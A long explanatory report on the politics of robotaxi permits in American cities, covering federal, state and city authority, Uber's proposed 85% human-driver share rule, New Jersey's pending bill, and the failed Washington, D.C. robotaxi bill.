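# Ride-hailing companies, unions and the politics of robotaxi permits in American cities

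## What a robotaxi company needs permission for, and from whom

A robotaxi is a driverless taxi that passengers order through an app and pay for by the trip. Robotaxis now carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities, most of them in the South and West, while New York, Boston and Washington, D.C. still keep them out. The difference is mostly legal. Ride-hailing companies, robotaxi operators and labour organisations lobby over the law because it determines whether a city gets robotaxis, how soon, and how many.

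Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs most of the American robotaxi service. It had about 4,000 cars and gave more than 500,000 rides a week in 14 cities as of 4 November 2026, according to *Waymo*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 cities a few days earlier, with 15 more American cities "up next". The counts may differ because Waymo opens a city in stages. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, described a gradual opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September. The service did not open to everyone in San Diego and Tampa who downloaded the app until mid-October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

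In February Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. The number of areas has roughly doubled in the nine months since, while weekly rides have grown by about a quarter. Most of the rides are still in California. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculated from state data that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, which would be around seven in ten of its rides nationwide.

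Waymo wants to grow much faster than that. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 and will pay for some of them out of $5 billion it borrowed in October. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Because Waymo is borrowing to buy cars, it needs permission to put them on the streets, and its stake in the timing of permits is as concrete as any union's.

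### Level 4, and how it differs from driver assistance

The standards body SAE divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the District of Columbia's transport department, places most commercial robotaxis at Level 4. At Level 2, by contrast, the car can steer and brake at the same time, but the human must watch the road throughout and counts as the driver even with both feet off the pedals. At Level 3, the car drives, but the human must take over when it signals.

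A Level 4 car does not need a human to take over as long as it stays within set limits, such as a mapped area, certain kinds of road and certain weather. If it reaches the edge of those limits, it has to bring itself to a safe state, for instance by pulling over. A Level 5 car would have no such limits.

Waymo employs remote operators who suggest a manoeuvre when the software is unsure, while the car keeps control of the driving. By Hubbard's figures, they made suggestions 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per hundred rides.

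Driver assistance leaves a licensed person in the seat, which matters to legislators because the police can ticket that person and an insurer can cover them. Without that person, "the driver" in many statutes refers to nobody. Much of the permission a robotaxi company needs involves deciding who or what takes the driver's place in law, and three levels of government each control part of that permission.

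### Federal rules for the vehicle

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety agency, writes the standards for how a vehicle must be built. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet those standards, and the agency does not test or approve the cars before they go on sale. It investigates suspected defects afterwards and orders a recall if it finds one. For a robotaxi, a recall often means a software update for the whole fleet, with no trip to a garage.

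A company needs no federal permit to run an ordinary car without a driver if it adds sensors and software but leaves the steering wheel and pedals in place.

Federal safety standards are written for cars with steering wheels, so the maker of a car without one has to ask NHTSA for an exemption. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds a vehicle with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 NHTSA cleared Zoox to charge fares, with a limit of 2,500 vehicles over two years. Zoox had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025, and it still needed state and local approval before it could start charging.

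Tesla did not go through the same process with its purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab. In September 2026, Bode wrote in *robotaxis*, a series on the site Techdirt, that NHTSA was investigating the Cybercabs Tesla had put on the road in Austin.

The Trump administration is loosening the vehicle standards. In June NHTSA proposed allowing robotaxis without brake pedals. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* describes a longer-term effort to write performance standards for automated driving itself, but no such standards exist yet, and Congress has passed no law on self-driving cars. For now, the federal government regulates the hardware and can recall a fleet with a safety defect, but it does not certify in advance that the software drives well.

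### State rules for the driver

States license drivers, register cars, write traffic law and decide who pays after a crash. For robotaxis, they first have to decide who counts as the driver. A national body of state law commissioners drafted one answer in 2019, the Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act, as a model for legislatures. Under the act, a company declares itself to the state as an "automated driving provider" and becomes the legal driver of every car it lists. If the car runs a red light, the company gets the ticket. If the company doesn't meet the safety rules, the state can suspend the cars' registration. Buckley and colleagues note that states have copied the model unevenly, and that some still treat Level 3 cars as fully automated while others start at Level 4.

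Companies often get permission in steps. A testing permit lets a company try its cars on public roads, usually without paying passengers and in many states with an employee at the wheel. A deployment permit lets it carry paying passengers in driverless cars. In California, the company needs permits from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles permits the driving, and the Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates Uber and Lyft, permits carrying passengers for money. A permit can also limit where a company operates. In August 2026 the commission approved a larger territory for Waymo that covers 18 counties and includes Sacramento and San Diego.

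States also set insurance minimums, though these can hardly keep out a company of Alphabet's size. *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (Smith, 2026) found such rules in 38 states, none of which requires more than $10 million of liability coverage.

State rules also affect some companies more than others. A bill in New Jersey would require self-driving cars to carry cameras plus at least two other kinds of sensor. Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras, so the bill would in effect exclude Tesla but not its competitors. California's permits have had a similar effect, though no bill spelled it out. In August 2026, Uber had no partner with the permits to run a paid driverless service in the state, according to The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. Slow permitting hurts companies still waiting for approval far more than the one that already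 has it, so an operator's praise or criticism of a state's rules may reflect whether it has its permits.

### City rules for the street

Cities have traditionally licensed taxis, managed the kerb and run the streets. They also deal with the consequences when robotaxis go wrong. Smart Cities Dive reports that robotaxis have driven into active crime scenes and flooded streets. They have also obstructed fire crews and other first responders often enough that NHTSA is trying to stop this. Robotaxis also add to traffic. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter.

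A city with full powers could limit the number of robotaxis (a fleet cap), charge them by the mile, set aside pick-up spots, or require a person in the car who can take over the driving (a safety-operator rule). American cities have only the authority that state law gives them, so each state decides which of these powers its cities have. Washington, D.C. is not part of a state, so Congress decides instead.

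A city that cannot regulate robotaxis may still have some leverage if it owns property the company wants to use. San Antonio's city government runs the international airport, and in its October announcement Waymo highlighted the city's agreement to let it pick up passengers there.

### Preemption, and three starting points

Preemption is when a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules on a subject. A number of states have preempted their cities on self-driving cars, and Congress could preempt the states. The argument for preemption is that a car that crosses a city boundary every few minutes cannot easily follow different rules each time. But Buckley and colleagues warn that broad federal preemption would limit what state and local agencies can do about practical problems on their own roads. Preemption also changes who wins, as the companies know, because a union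 with allies on a city council may have few in the state capitol.

How much any of this matters in a given place depends on what state law already provides.

In some states the law already allows driverless service, so a company can start once it gets whatever permit the state requires, and opponents have to pass a new restriction to stop it. Axios' *The potential roadblocks to Waymo's national rollout*, from late 2025, put these states at "about half the country". That is consistent with a more exact survey of state laws from June 2023, reproduced by Buckley and colleagues, in which 23 states allowed deployment, three for commercial use only, while ten more states and D.C. allowed only testing. The total has probably not changed much since, because Axios lists seven states where bills on self-driving cars have failed (Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia, Washington and Illinois).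 The number of states where a company can actually charge for driverless rides today is probably lower.

Elsewhere, the law does not mention driverless cars. A company can argue that whatever the vehicle code does not forbid is legal, and its opponents can answer that the code was plainly written for human drivers. The question stays open until a court or legislature settles it. Waymo says it is seeking "legal clarity" in Minnesota, among other states. Where state law is unclear, cities tend to pursue their own rules. Several members of the Minneapolis city council have shown interest in requiring safety operators, and Portland and New Orleans are working on ordinances for the robotaxis already testing on their streets.

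In New York and Washington, D.C., the law requires a human at the wheel, so a robotaxi company has to get a new law passed, and its opponents succeed if no bill passes. Since most bills in most legislatures fail, this gives opponents a large advantage. It largely explains why unions with no power to ban robotaxis in Phoenix or Austin have been able to hold them off in the north-east.

### The companies and the labour organisations

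Waymo, Zoox and Tesla want permission to operate. To help get it, Waymo hired Justin Kintz in September 2025 to lead global policy. He had run Uber's policy team when Uber faced widespread opposition.

Uber, the largest American ride-hailing platform, matches riders with drivers who use their own cars. It is both a partner and a rival of Waymo. Riders in Austin and Atlanta book Waymo's cars through Uber's app, but Waymo plans to switch to its own app there from January 2028. Uber is also arranging to get its own robotaxis, including 10,000 from the manufacturer Rivian, and it lobbies for laws that would keep human drivers on any app that offers driverless rides. Lyft, its smaller competitor, partners with Waymo in Nashville and also favours a mix of human-driven and driverless cars.

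The International Brotherhood of Teamsters is the most visible labour opponent. Its members include truck and delivery drivers, who probably worry more about driverless lorries than about driverless taxis. The Transport Workers Union represents bus and subway workers, especially in New York. Most members of 32BJ SEIU, an East Coast branch of the Service Employees International Union, are cleaners, doormen and security guards.

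None of those three developed around app drivers, for a legal reason. Most Uber and Lyft drivers are independent contractors, and federal labour law gives independent contractors no right to bargain collectively. The groups that speak for them have had to take other forms. The App Drivers Union organises Uber and Lyft drivers in Massachusetts, with support from 32BJ SEIU and the Machinists union. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance is a membership organisation of yellow-cab and app drivers in New York City. The Independent Drivers Guild, an affiliate of the Machinists, also organises app drivers in New York. It began in 2016 under an agreement with Uber, and rival organisers have criticised it for that.

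## Uber's proposal to keep human drivers on every robotaxi app

In 2026, Uber began asking legislators to require any app that offers robotaxis to offer rides with human drivers as well. Uber calls such an app a hybrid network and already runs one in Austin and Atlanta, where a rider who orders a car may get a Waymo or a human driver. The most specific version of the proposal, a draft that an Uber lobbyist circulated in New Jersey, would require human drivers to provide at least 85% of the rides on any such app for three years.

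Under a human-share rule, the robotaxis have no one at the wheel. Human drivers use other cars, usually their own, and the app sends each rider either a robotaxi or a human-driven car. This is easy to confuse with a safety-operator rule. Novara Media's *Uber Is Suddenly Sticking up for Workers’ Rights Now Robotaxis Are Here*, for example, describes hybrid networks as a requirement for human drivers to sit in the robotaxis.

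Uber wants lawmakers to slow the rollout of robotaxis even though it has committed more than $10 billion to them. It owns a ride-hailing app but not the technology that drives the cars, so a robotaxi operator with its own app can do without Uber.

### What Uber sold, and what it has bought since

Uber once planned to build its own self-driving system, but in 2020 it gave up and sold its self-driving unit, Advanced Technologies Group, to the start-up Aurora Innovation. *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026) puts the price at about $4 billion, a little over half of the unit's $7.25 billion valuation a year earlier.

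Since then Uber has relied on other companies' technology. Sellers, summarising a Financial Times report on Uber's lobbying, wrote that the company has put more than $10 billion into buying vehicles and stakes in self-driving companies. Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push*, from May, more cautiously described "up to $10 billion in potential autonomous vehicle bets". Uber will probably pay part of the total only when the cars arrive. It can afford to, with adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation of $3.0 billion in the third quarter alone, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026).

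Uber partners with more than 25 self-driving developers. In what is probably the largest American arrangement, Lucid makes the cars and Nuro makes the driving system (Nusca, 2025, *Uber, Lucid, Nuro partner to launch 20,000 U.S. robotaxis*). Uber also plans to offer Volkswagen's robotaxis in Los Angeles and WeRide's in Madrid, and it has started in London with 15 cars from the British firm Wayve.

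So far these deals have produced few cars. On 4 November 2026 Uber announced that it would have more than 2,000 autonomous cars by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). That is half as many as Waymo runs today and a tenth as many as it plans to have by the end of 2027. In September, by Novara Media's count, Americans could book a self-driving car through Uber in four cities, while Waymo was operating in 14. Waymo supplies the cars in two of Uber's four cities.

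Sachin Kansal, Uber's chief product officer, has said that the company is "not in the race to be an L4 autonomy provider" and is instead building infrastructure for the companies that are. *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules*, the Next Web article that quotes him, reports that Uber is fitting hundreds of cars with sensors to gather driving data for its partners. The data should help smaller developers catch up with Waymo. Uber would benefit if they did, because many interchangeable robotaxi companies would need someone to match their cars with riders.

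### The company between the rider and the car

In the third quarter, Uber's customers took 4.1 billion trips, including deliveries, and paid $59.8 billion for them. Uber recorded $14.8 billion of that as revenue. Robotaxis accounted for less than 0.5% of its trips, according to the Financial Times. The true share may be much lower, since Uber refers only to "millions" of autonomous trips a year, and ten million would be about 0.06% of all trips at its current annual rate.

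Robotaxis are not yet hurting Uber much, but the company worries about who will control bookings later. Uber takes a cut when a rider books a Waymo through its app and gets nothing when the rider uses Waymo's own app. A developer with 50 cars and no customers has good reason to accept Uber's terms, because Uber can fill the cars from the first day, but a company with 4,000 cars and a well-known app has much less reason to accept them.

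Waymo has accordingly been moving away from Uber. The two companies fought in court over trade secrets in 2017 and reconciled in 2023, when Waymo put cars on Uber's app in Phoenix. Ride AI, a weekly newsletter on transport technology, reported that the Phoenix partnership "quietly ended" in May 2026. Waymo is due to switch to its own app in Austin and Atlanta in 2028. Relations between the companies are poor. In late April, Uber's chief technology officer posted a video of what he called a "scary @Waymo moment" in San Francisco. *Robotaxi war is at full-throttle!* (Denning, 2026) describes this as a very unusual thing for an executive to do to a partner.

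### The white paper of May 2026

Uber set out its public case in a policy paper, *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026), which is more candid than companies usually are about their own plans. Uber writes that robotaxis could mean less work for many drivers in the long run, and that new jobs in maintenance and remote operations are unlikely to absorb most of the drivers who lose work. It also admits that robotaxis could worsen congestion, since a car with no driver to pay can keep circling empty as long as the likely fares cover its running costs. A human driver tends to log off when business is slow.

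Harry Hartfield, Uber's director of policy on autonomous vehicles and AI, told Axios that the company would not get robotaxis into Chicago, Boston or New York without engaging on the difficult issues. "There has not been a new AV law in five years," he said. On this account, the paper's guaranteed role for human drivers is a concession that could overcome union opposition to a bill, and it would speed up rather than delay robotaxis in the cities that now keep them out. That reasoning is plausible for Albany or Boston, but it works less well for New Jersey, where legislators already had a bill moving and Uber's lobbyist proposed a further restriction.

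The paper gives several reasons for mixing humans and robotaxis:

- Uber serves 8,000 American cities where it expects robotaxis to remain unworkable for the foreseeable future. Even in the San Francisco area, robotaxis have spread through some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods but not to Oakland.
- Robotaxis sometimes stop working all at once, as they did in recent outages in San Francisco and Wuhan, and people still need to get home.
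- Some riders need a driver's help, for instance to fold a wheelchair and put it in the boot.
- Demand rises and falls during the day, and human drivers can cover the peaks.
- A gradual change gives drivers time to find other work.

Most of these are good reasons for a city to have human drivers, but weaker reasons to require them on every app. Waymo's customers can open Uber if Waymo's cars freeze in a blackout, and people in Oakland can use Uber if Waymo doesn't serve them. The argument for a rule on each app also depends on the claim that a robotaxi company could take so many of the profitable downtown rides that apps with human drivers could no longer serve everyone else. This could happen, but Uber doesn't show in the paper that it has happened anywhere.

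Uber's evidence that hybrid networks work is also weak. It reports that trips are up and earnings "have stayed consistent" in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where robotaxis and drivers shared its app, but it gives no figures. It also lost the Phoenix partnership the month it published the paper.

Uber warns in the paper that protections for drivers could end up drawing robotaxis to the cities that adopted them. Some cities pay for drivers' benefits, or guarantee their pay, through rules tied to fares. Those rules make human rides more expensive, so a robotaxi company saves more by replacing drivers there than elsewhere. The incentive is real, though Uber would also like cheaper labour rules.

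Uber does not propose a minimum percentage of rides with human drivers anywhere in the paper. On congestion, it mentions road pricing, kerb management and standards for how fully a fleet must be used.

### The New Jersey draft

Uber's proposed minimum share of rides for human drivers became public in July 2026, when Aarian Marshall of WIRED obtained documents from New Jersey through a public-records request. They included proposed legal language that an Uber lobbyist had circulated. According to eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026), which summarises WIRED's report, the main provision would require human drivers to complete 85% of rides for three years on any platform offering driverless service.

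As of July no one had enacted the language, and it was not in the bill pending in the legislature. In September the Financial Times still described it as a proposal by Uber's lobbyists.

Accounts of the draft differ on which companies the rule covers, which matters a good deal to Waymo. According to eWeek, it applies to any platform, so Waymo could comply by putting its cars on Uber's or Lyft's app, where those companies' human-driven rides would count towards the 85%. According to Sellers, it applies to any robotaxi operator. Read strictly, that would oblige Waymo to employ or contract drivers even if it only supplied cars to Uber. The first version makes more commercial sense for Uber, since it sends competitors to Uber for human rides. Under either version, an app with only driverless cars would be illegal.

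### The bill already before the New Jersey legislature

The pending bill (S1677 in the Senate and A3968 in the Assembly) is strict even without Uber's language. Senator Andrew Zwicker and Assemblyman Rob Karabinchak sponsor the bill, which would create a three-year pilot programme, the state's first for self-driving vehicles, and a task force to oversee it. According to Asianet Newsable, the bill would also require state approval and at least $5 million of insurance, and would limit robotaxi routes, including a ban from school zones and busy pedestrian areas.

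It is less clear how long a person would have to stay in the car. In March, the bill required a human driver in every self-driving car for three years, according to New Jersey 101.5, and Waymo warned that this could delay its service until 2028. *Driverless cars in New Jersey?* (Queally, 2026) still described such a requirement in late June. But Ride AI reported in July that companies would have to complete 50,000 miles of supervised testing in the state before running driverless commercial service, which suggests that they could remove the person after that. Legislators may have softened the bill in between.

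The 85% human-share rule in Uber's draft would begin to have an effect only if the state let companies remove the person from their self-driving cars. If every car had to have that person on board for the whole pilot, there would be no driverless rides for the rule to limit.

The best-known provision is the sensor requirement, which would shut out Tesla's present robotaxis. It calls for two kinds of sensor besides cameras, which in practice would usually be radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Zwicker became interested in robotaxis after riding in a Waymo in Phoenix. In remarks quoted by InsideEVs, he said he doesn't think there is enough evidence that "a single sensor with software" can handle what humans can. Ride AI noted that New Jersey will be the first state to put this kind of hardware requirement into statute if the bill passes.

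Waymo, Zoox and most other developers already build cars this way. Tesla's campaign page *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677* asks customers to lobby against the bill and claims that it "specifically bans Tesla from the New Jersey market". That claim is overstated, because the bill names no company and Tesla could add sensors. InsideEVs found that the bill names no specific hardware, so a future sensor could qualify, although an opinion piece in the New Jersey Globe claimed that it requires lidar and radar.

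Committees in both chambers had advanced the bill by early July, according to EVwire, and Ride AI expected a vote later in the year. Legislators could still amend the bill to include Uber's language before they vote on a final text.

### The arithmetic of 85%

Suppose an app gives H human-driven rides and R robotaxi rides in some period. The rule requires H to be at least 85% of the total, H + R. Rearranged, that gives

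R ≤ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) × H, or about 0.176 × H.

An app can therefore provide at most about 18 robotaxi rides for every 100 rides with human drivers. A small robotaxi service of 1,000 rides a day would require about 5,667 human-driven rides a day, or nearly 380 drivers working every day if each gives 15 rides in a shift. An app with no human drivers would not be allowed to provide any robotaxi rides.

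The same formula leaves a company that already has drivers plenty of room to add robotaxis. An app with 100,000 human rides a day in New Jersey could add more than 17,600 robotaxi rides without recruiting another driver. Across its whole business, Uber's robotaxi share could grow at least thirtyfold before reaching 15%. Uber expects to have so few robotaxis by 2027 that the rule would probably not constrain it during the three years.

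A rule like this would be very hard for Waymo to meet. Waymo now provides more than 500,000 robotaxi rides a week. If the rule applied to all of them, its app would also need at least 2.8 million human-driven rides a week. Waymo would have to build a ride-hailing platform several times the size of its robotaxi business or put its cars on an existing one.

The rule would also create odd incentives, because it counts rides rather than miles or hours. An app close to the limit could subsidise very short human-driven trips to make room for long robotaxi trips. If robotaxis took riders away from the app's own drivers, H would fall, and so would the number of robotaxi rides allowed.

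### Testing the efficiency case

A company with only driverless cars has to own enough of them for the busiest hour, and many stand idle the rest of the day. Human drivers with their own cars can work when demand is high and go home when it is low. In the white paper, Uber claims that hybrid networks would therefore need fewer robotaxis and use them more fully.

To check this, suppose a city needs 1,000 cars for three hours of the day and 400 for the other 21. Total demand is 3 × 1,000 + 21 × 400 = 11,400 car-hours.

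A driverless fleet large enough for the peak would need 1,000 cars. They would be available for 24,000 car-hours a day but busy for only 11,400, or 47.5%. A fleet of 400 robotaxis would be busy all day, and human drivers would supply the other 600 cars during the three-hour peak. Those drivers would work 1,800 car-hours, about 16% of the 11,400. If rides are proportional to car-hours, an 85% human share would leave enough work for only about 71 robotaxis running around the clock.

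| Arrangement | Robotaxis | Robotaxi time in use | Human car-hours | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless only, sized for the peak | 1,000 | 47.5% | 0 | 0% |
| Robotaxis all day, humans at the peak | 400 | 100% | 1,800 | 16% |
| 85% human share | 71 | 100% | 9,696 | 85% |

Uber is right that keeping some human drivers is more efficient. In this example, a mixed service needs 600 fewer robotaxis than a driverless one and leaves none of them idle. But the efficient human share is about 16%, and Uber's lobbyist asked for 85%. With a three-hour peak, the same reasoning would support an 85% share only if peak demand were about 46 times demand at other hours, which is not true of any city.

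The example also makes the mixed service look better than it would be in practice. Real robotaxis need charging and cleaning, so a fleet of exactly 400 would fall short. An operator can schedule that work for quiet hours and put idle cars to other uses. S&P Global (2026) expects Uber to keep its own robotaxis running nearly around the clock by having them carry deliveries as well as passengers. An operator can also raise fares at rush hour, as Uber has done for years, which reduces peak demand.

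A company has a financial reason to choose the efficient mix of robotaxis and human drivers without a law, because it loses its own money if it gets the mix wrong. An extra robotaxi is worth buying if it saves more on drivers than it costs to own. Suppose it costs $60 a day to own and saves $15 for every hour it replaces a human driver. It must then work four hours a day to break even, so human drivers are cheaper for a three-hour peak. If the daily cost falls to $30, the robotaxi breaks even after two hours and becomes the cheaper choice. The right mix depends on costs that will change, probably quickly, and a percentage fixed by statute would not change with them.

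This leaves room for a rule where the companies' mistakes harm other people. Waymo's parent is rich enough to win customers by putting more cars in a city than the rides justify, and the extra cars would take up road space. Waymo's cars already drive nearly half their miles in California without a rider. But a charge on empty miles would address that directly, and it would apply equally to an Uber driver circling the airport without a passenger.

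Uber's efficiency argument is also in tension with its argument about jobs. With no robotaxis, human drivers in the example would work all 11,400 car-hours. In the efficient mix they work 1,800, a fall of 84%, and all of it in a short shift at rush hour. That mix would do little for a legislator who wants to preserve drivers' work. An 85% share for human drivers would preserve most of it, but would sacrifice the efficiency that Uber advertises.

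It is fairer to judge the 85% rule as a way of protecting workers during a transition. Legislatures sometimes slow a change to spare the people it hurts. Even so, the draft as reported is oddly designed. The share would stay at 85% for three years and then lapse, which might only postpone the sudden displacement that Uber warns about. A phased transition, which Uber's white paper recommends, would lower the share in steps. A quota on rides also doesn't raise drivers' earnings per ride or guarantee any particular driver work.

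### Regulatory capture, or protection from a monopoly

Greg Rogers of the Innovation Majority Institute, a think tank, has called Uber's plan an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning that a rule supposed to serve the public would instead serve a company in the industry. According to The Next Web, Rogers argues that forcing a single business model on the market amounts to charging rent to everyone who wants to operate. Waymo, for example, has robotaxis but no drivers, so it would have to go to Uber or Lyft, and both could charge whatever they wanted.

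Uber replies that without such a rule Waymo will have a monopoly and drivers will lose their work. It made this case to the council in Washington, D.C., where its policy chief, Javi Correoso, also argued that one robotaxi displaces roughly four drivers. A monopoly is plausible. In August Waymo was the only company giving paid robotaxi rides in California, and it has a long lead and a parent company that can cover its losses for years.

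Waymo's monopoly in California covers only robotaxis, since its customers can also choose Uber or Lyft. An 85% rule would be a poor way to break that monopoly. Zoox and Tesla, the most likely competitors with apps of their own, have no large pool of human drivers either, so the rule would shut them out along with Waymo. It would help developers such as Nuro and WeRide that are willing to sell rides through Uber. More companies might well make robotaxis as a result, but people could book them only on apps that already have human drivers.

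A legislature worried mainly about monopoly would have other options. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, recommends open entry, a ban on contracts that lock a party in, and a way for riders to reach competing networks in one place. The last would give riders much of the convenience Uber offers without making Uber the gatekeeper. The article also proposes requiring robotaxi companies to keep enough cars for emergencies, which would address Uber's concern about reliability with more robotaxis rather than more drivers.

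According to Ride AI, Waymo doesn't oppose hybrid networks in principle, only rules that would make any single model a legal requirement. Waymo also argues that such rules are unnecessary because it already operates alongside human-driven apps in several cities. That is true today, but it is less reassuring about a future in which robotaxis are much cheaper than human drivers and those apps have lost most of their riders. Waymo has its own interest in opposing the rules, because running its app lets it set prices and decide where to expand. It has still accepted partners where they were useful, including Uber in Austin and Lyft in Nashville.

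Like Uber, Lyft has an app and human drivers but no self-driving system of its own. It favours a mix of human-driven and driverless cars, and a human-share rule would make it one of very few companies that could supply the human-driven rides a robotaxi company needed. Lyft testified at the D.C. hearing in July, but the reports on the New Jersey draft mention only Uber's lobbyist. Lyft may be content to let Uber take the criticism for a rule that would help them both.

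The two companies have supported a rule like this before. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Uber Wants to Make It Illegal to Operate Your Own Self-Driving Car* attacked a set of principles, backed by Uber, Lyft and Zipcar among others, under which only shared fleets could run self-driving cars in dense urban areas. Supporters cited affordability, safety and lower emissions. The institute generally campaigns against regulation, but it had a point that the restriction would have reserved city centres for companies like the ones endorsing it.

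### Two theories of why companies ask for regulation

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a strategy they called raising rivals' costs. A company can profit from a rule that makes its own business more expensive, as long as the rule hurts its competitors more. The competitors then have to charge more or sell less, and the company can take their customers or raise its own prices. Unlike in a price war, the company doesn't have to lose money first. A standard example is a highly mechanised firm that welcomes higher wages across its industry because competitors with more workers will struggle to pay them. Uber's case is the reverse, because Uber already has human drivers and is asking for a rule that would force an automated competitor to find some.

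If this is what Uber is doing, it should favour restrictions it can already meet, such as a human-share rule. It should be less keen on measures that would burden its partners' robotaxis as much as Waymo's, such as a fleet cap or a charge per mile. The white paper is some evidence against the simplest version of this theory, since it mentions congestion pricing as a policy that could help, and that would apply to Uber's own cars too. The theory also implies that Uber will lose interest in a human share once its own robotaxis approach 15% of rides. A rule that lapses after three years would suit a company that expects its partners to have caught up by then.

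Bruce Yandle, another economist, published his theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" in the same year. The name comes from laws in the American South that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal liquor while the shops were shut. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about the Baptists. Yandle argued that regulation tends to last when it has both kinds of supporter, and that the group with the moral argument often neglects the details that determine who profits.

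Applied to robotaxis, this predicts that Uber will make its case in terms of drivers, disabled riders and neglected neighbourhoods, and that it will find allies among people it used to fight. Both have happened. The Financial Times reported that Uber has worked with unions in Washington and New Jersey after years of resisting them. Novara Media notes that in Seattle, Uber repeatedly challenged laws that would have given drivers collective bargaining rights. Uber has even approached the taxi industry. In *Uber's About-Face*, Steinhorn (2026) recalls that almost everyone at Uber had a "deep hatred" of taxis when she joined in 2014.

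Other companies have Baptists too. Axios notes that as Waymo promotes its safety research, doctors are arguing that self-driving cars should be a public health imperative. Tesla's campaign page in New Jersey appeals to parents, older people, people with disabilities and rural communities. These groups may be right, and so may the unions. Yandle's theory helps explain which groups end up on the same side and why a bill takes its form, but it can't show whether the bill is a good idea.

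The companies' opinions have changed with their competitive positions. In 2017, General Motors backed state bills restricting who could deploy self-driving cars, arguing that an unsafe competitor could turn the public against the technology. A coalition that included Uber, Lyft and Waymo opposed the bills because they "would favor one company". Uber was still developing its own self-driving system at the time.

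The unions don't fit the Baptist role neatly either, since their members could lose jobs and they could lose the chance to organise drivers. Manny Pastreich, the president of 32BJ SEIU, told the Financial Times that the union and Uber had occasionally been on the same side, that the pressure had helped delay the next stages of the rollout, and that the union was not counting on Uber's support to last. A former Uber executive told the paper that "for AVs to scale, drivers have to lose." Uber also needs robotaxis to scale, through its own app, and drivers will then be competing with Uber's robotaxis as well as Waymo's.

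## Washington, D.C.: the robotaxi bill that failed in November 2026

Uber and several unions opposed a robotaxi bill that failed in Washington, D.C., in 2026. The D.C. Council's Committee on Transportation and the Environment deadlocked on the bill on 12 November. Bash (2026) reported in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* that the vote killed it. The committee's chairman, Charles Allen, had written the bill.

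D.C.'s council writes the traffic laws that a state legislature would write elsewhere. Congress gets 30 days to review each new D.C. law, but this bill never reached Congress. The city's own politicians and officials delayed and defeated it.

### Testing with a person at the wheel

Companies have tested self-driving cars on D.C. streets since at least 2018. A presentation from the Maryland Department of Transportation (2025) lists Ford and its partner Argo first, then Optimus Ride, which delivered food and later carried passengers around the Navy Yard. Waymo came for a "road trip" in 2024 and returned indefinitely in 2025, the year Zoox arrived. Three other companies that gave the city notice of testing are now inactive, according to the District Department of Transportation's web page *Autonomous Vehicles (AVs) in the District*.

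All of these companies have had to keep a person in the car, although the council did not originally intend that requirement to be permanent. Masley traces the history in *What's blocking Waymo in DC and how can we fix it?* Masley wants D.C. to legalise robotaxis and wrote the piece for fellow advocates, but most of its dates come from public documents.

In 2020 the council told DDOT to create a testing permit, which could cover cars with only a remote operator. DDOT published draft rules in January 2022 but never finished them, so Waymo and others had no permit to apply for when they arrived in 2024. The council then passed a stopgap that banned driverless testing until a permit existed. It renewed the ban several times, including through the *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Requirement Congressional Review Emergency Amendment Act of 2025*, and made it permanent in March 2025, when DDOT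 still offered no permit.

### A study due in October 2022

The 2020 law also gave DDOT until 1 October 2022 to recommend how the city could safely allow self-driving cars. According to Masley, DDOT was still trying to hire a consultant for the work in July 2024. It promised Allen the report for autumn 2025, then told him in September to expect it "in the new year, timeline unknown".

DDOT blamed budget cuts for the delay, but the report was already more than two years late when Congress froze nearly $1 billion of D.C.'s local funds in March 2025. Stephanie Dock, who manages DDOT's programme on self-driving cars, gave a more believable explanation at a panel in 2025. She said that the industry was changing faster than the department could write rules, and that a report recommending legislation needed a lot of signatures.

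Allen refused to hold a hearing on any robotaxi bill until the late report appeared. A more permissive bill from Kenyan McDuffie, then a council member, sat in Allen's committee from July 2025. That December, Axios' *Why D.C. hasn't greenlit Waymo and other robotaxis* (2025) described the city's driverless future as "bogged down in bureaucracy".

Masley argues that Allen gave DDOT a veto over the council by waiting for it when no law required him to. Allen had defended waiting in a December 2025 newsletter, writing that a new law might achieve nothing if the mayor and DDOT didn't want to issue permits. DDOT's record on testing permits supports his concern. But if he distrusted the department that much, it was odd to let it decide when the council could start work.

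DDOT (2026) released a report on 15 April, three and a half years late and without the recommendations the law had asked for. Buckley and colleagues left those to a final report, and DDOT promised a further document on legislation that summer.

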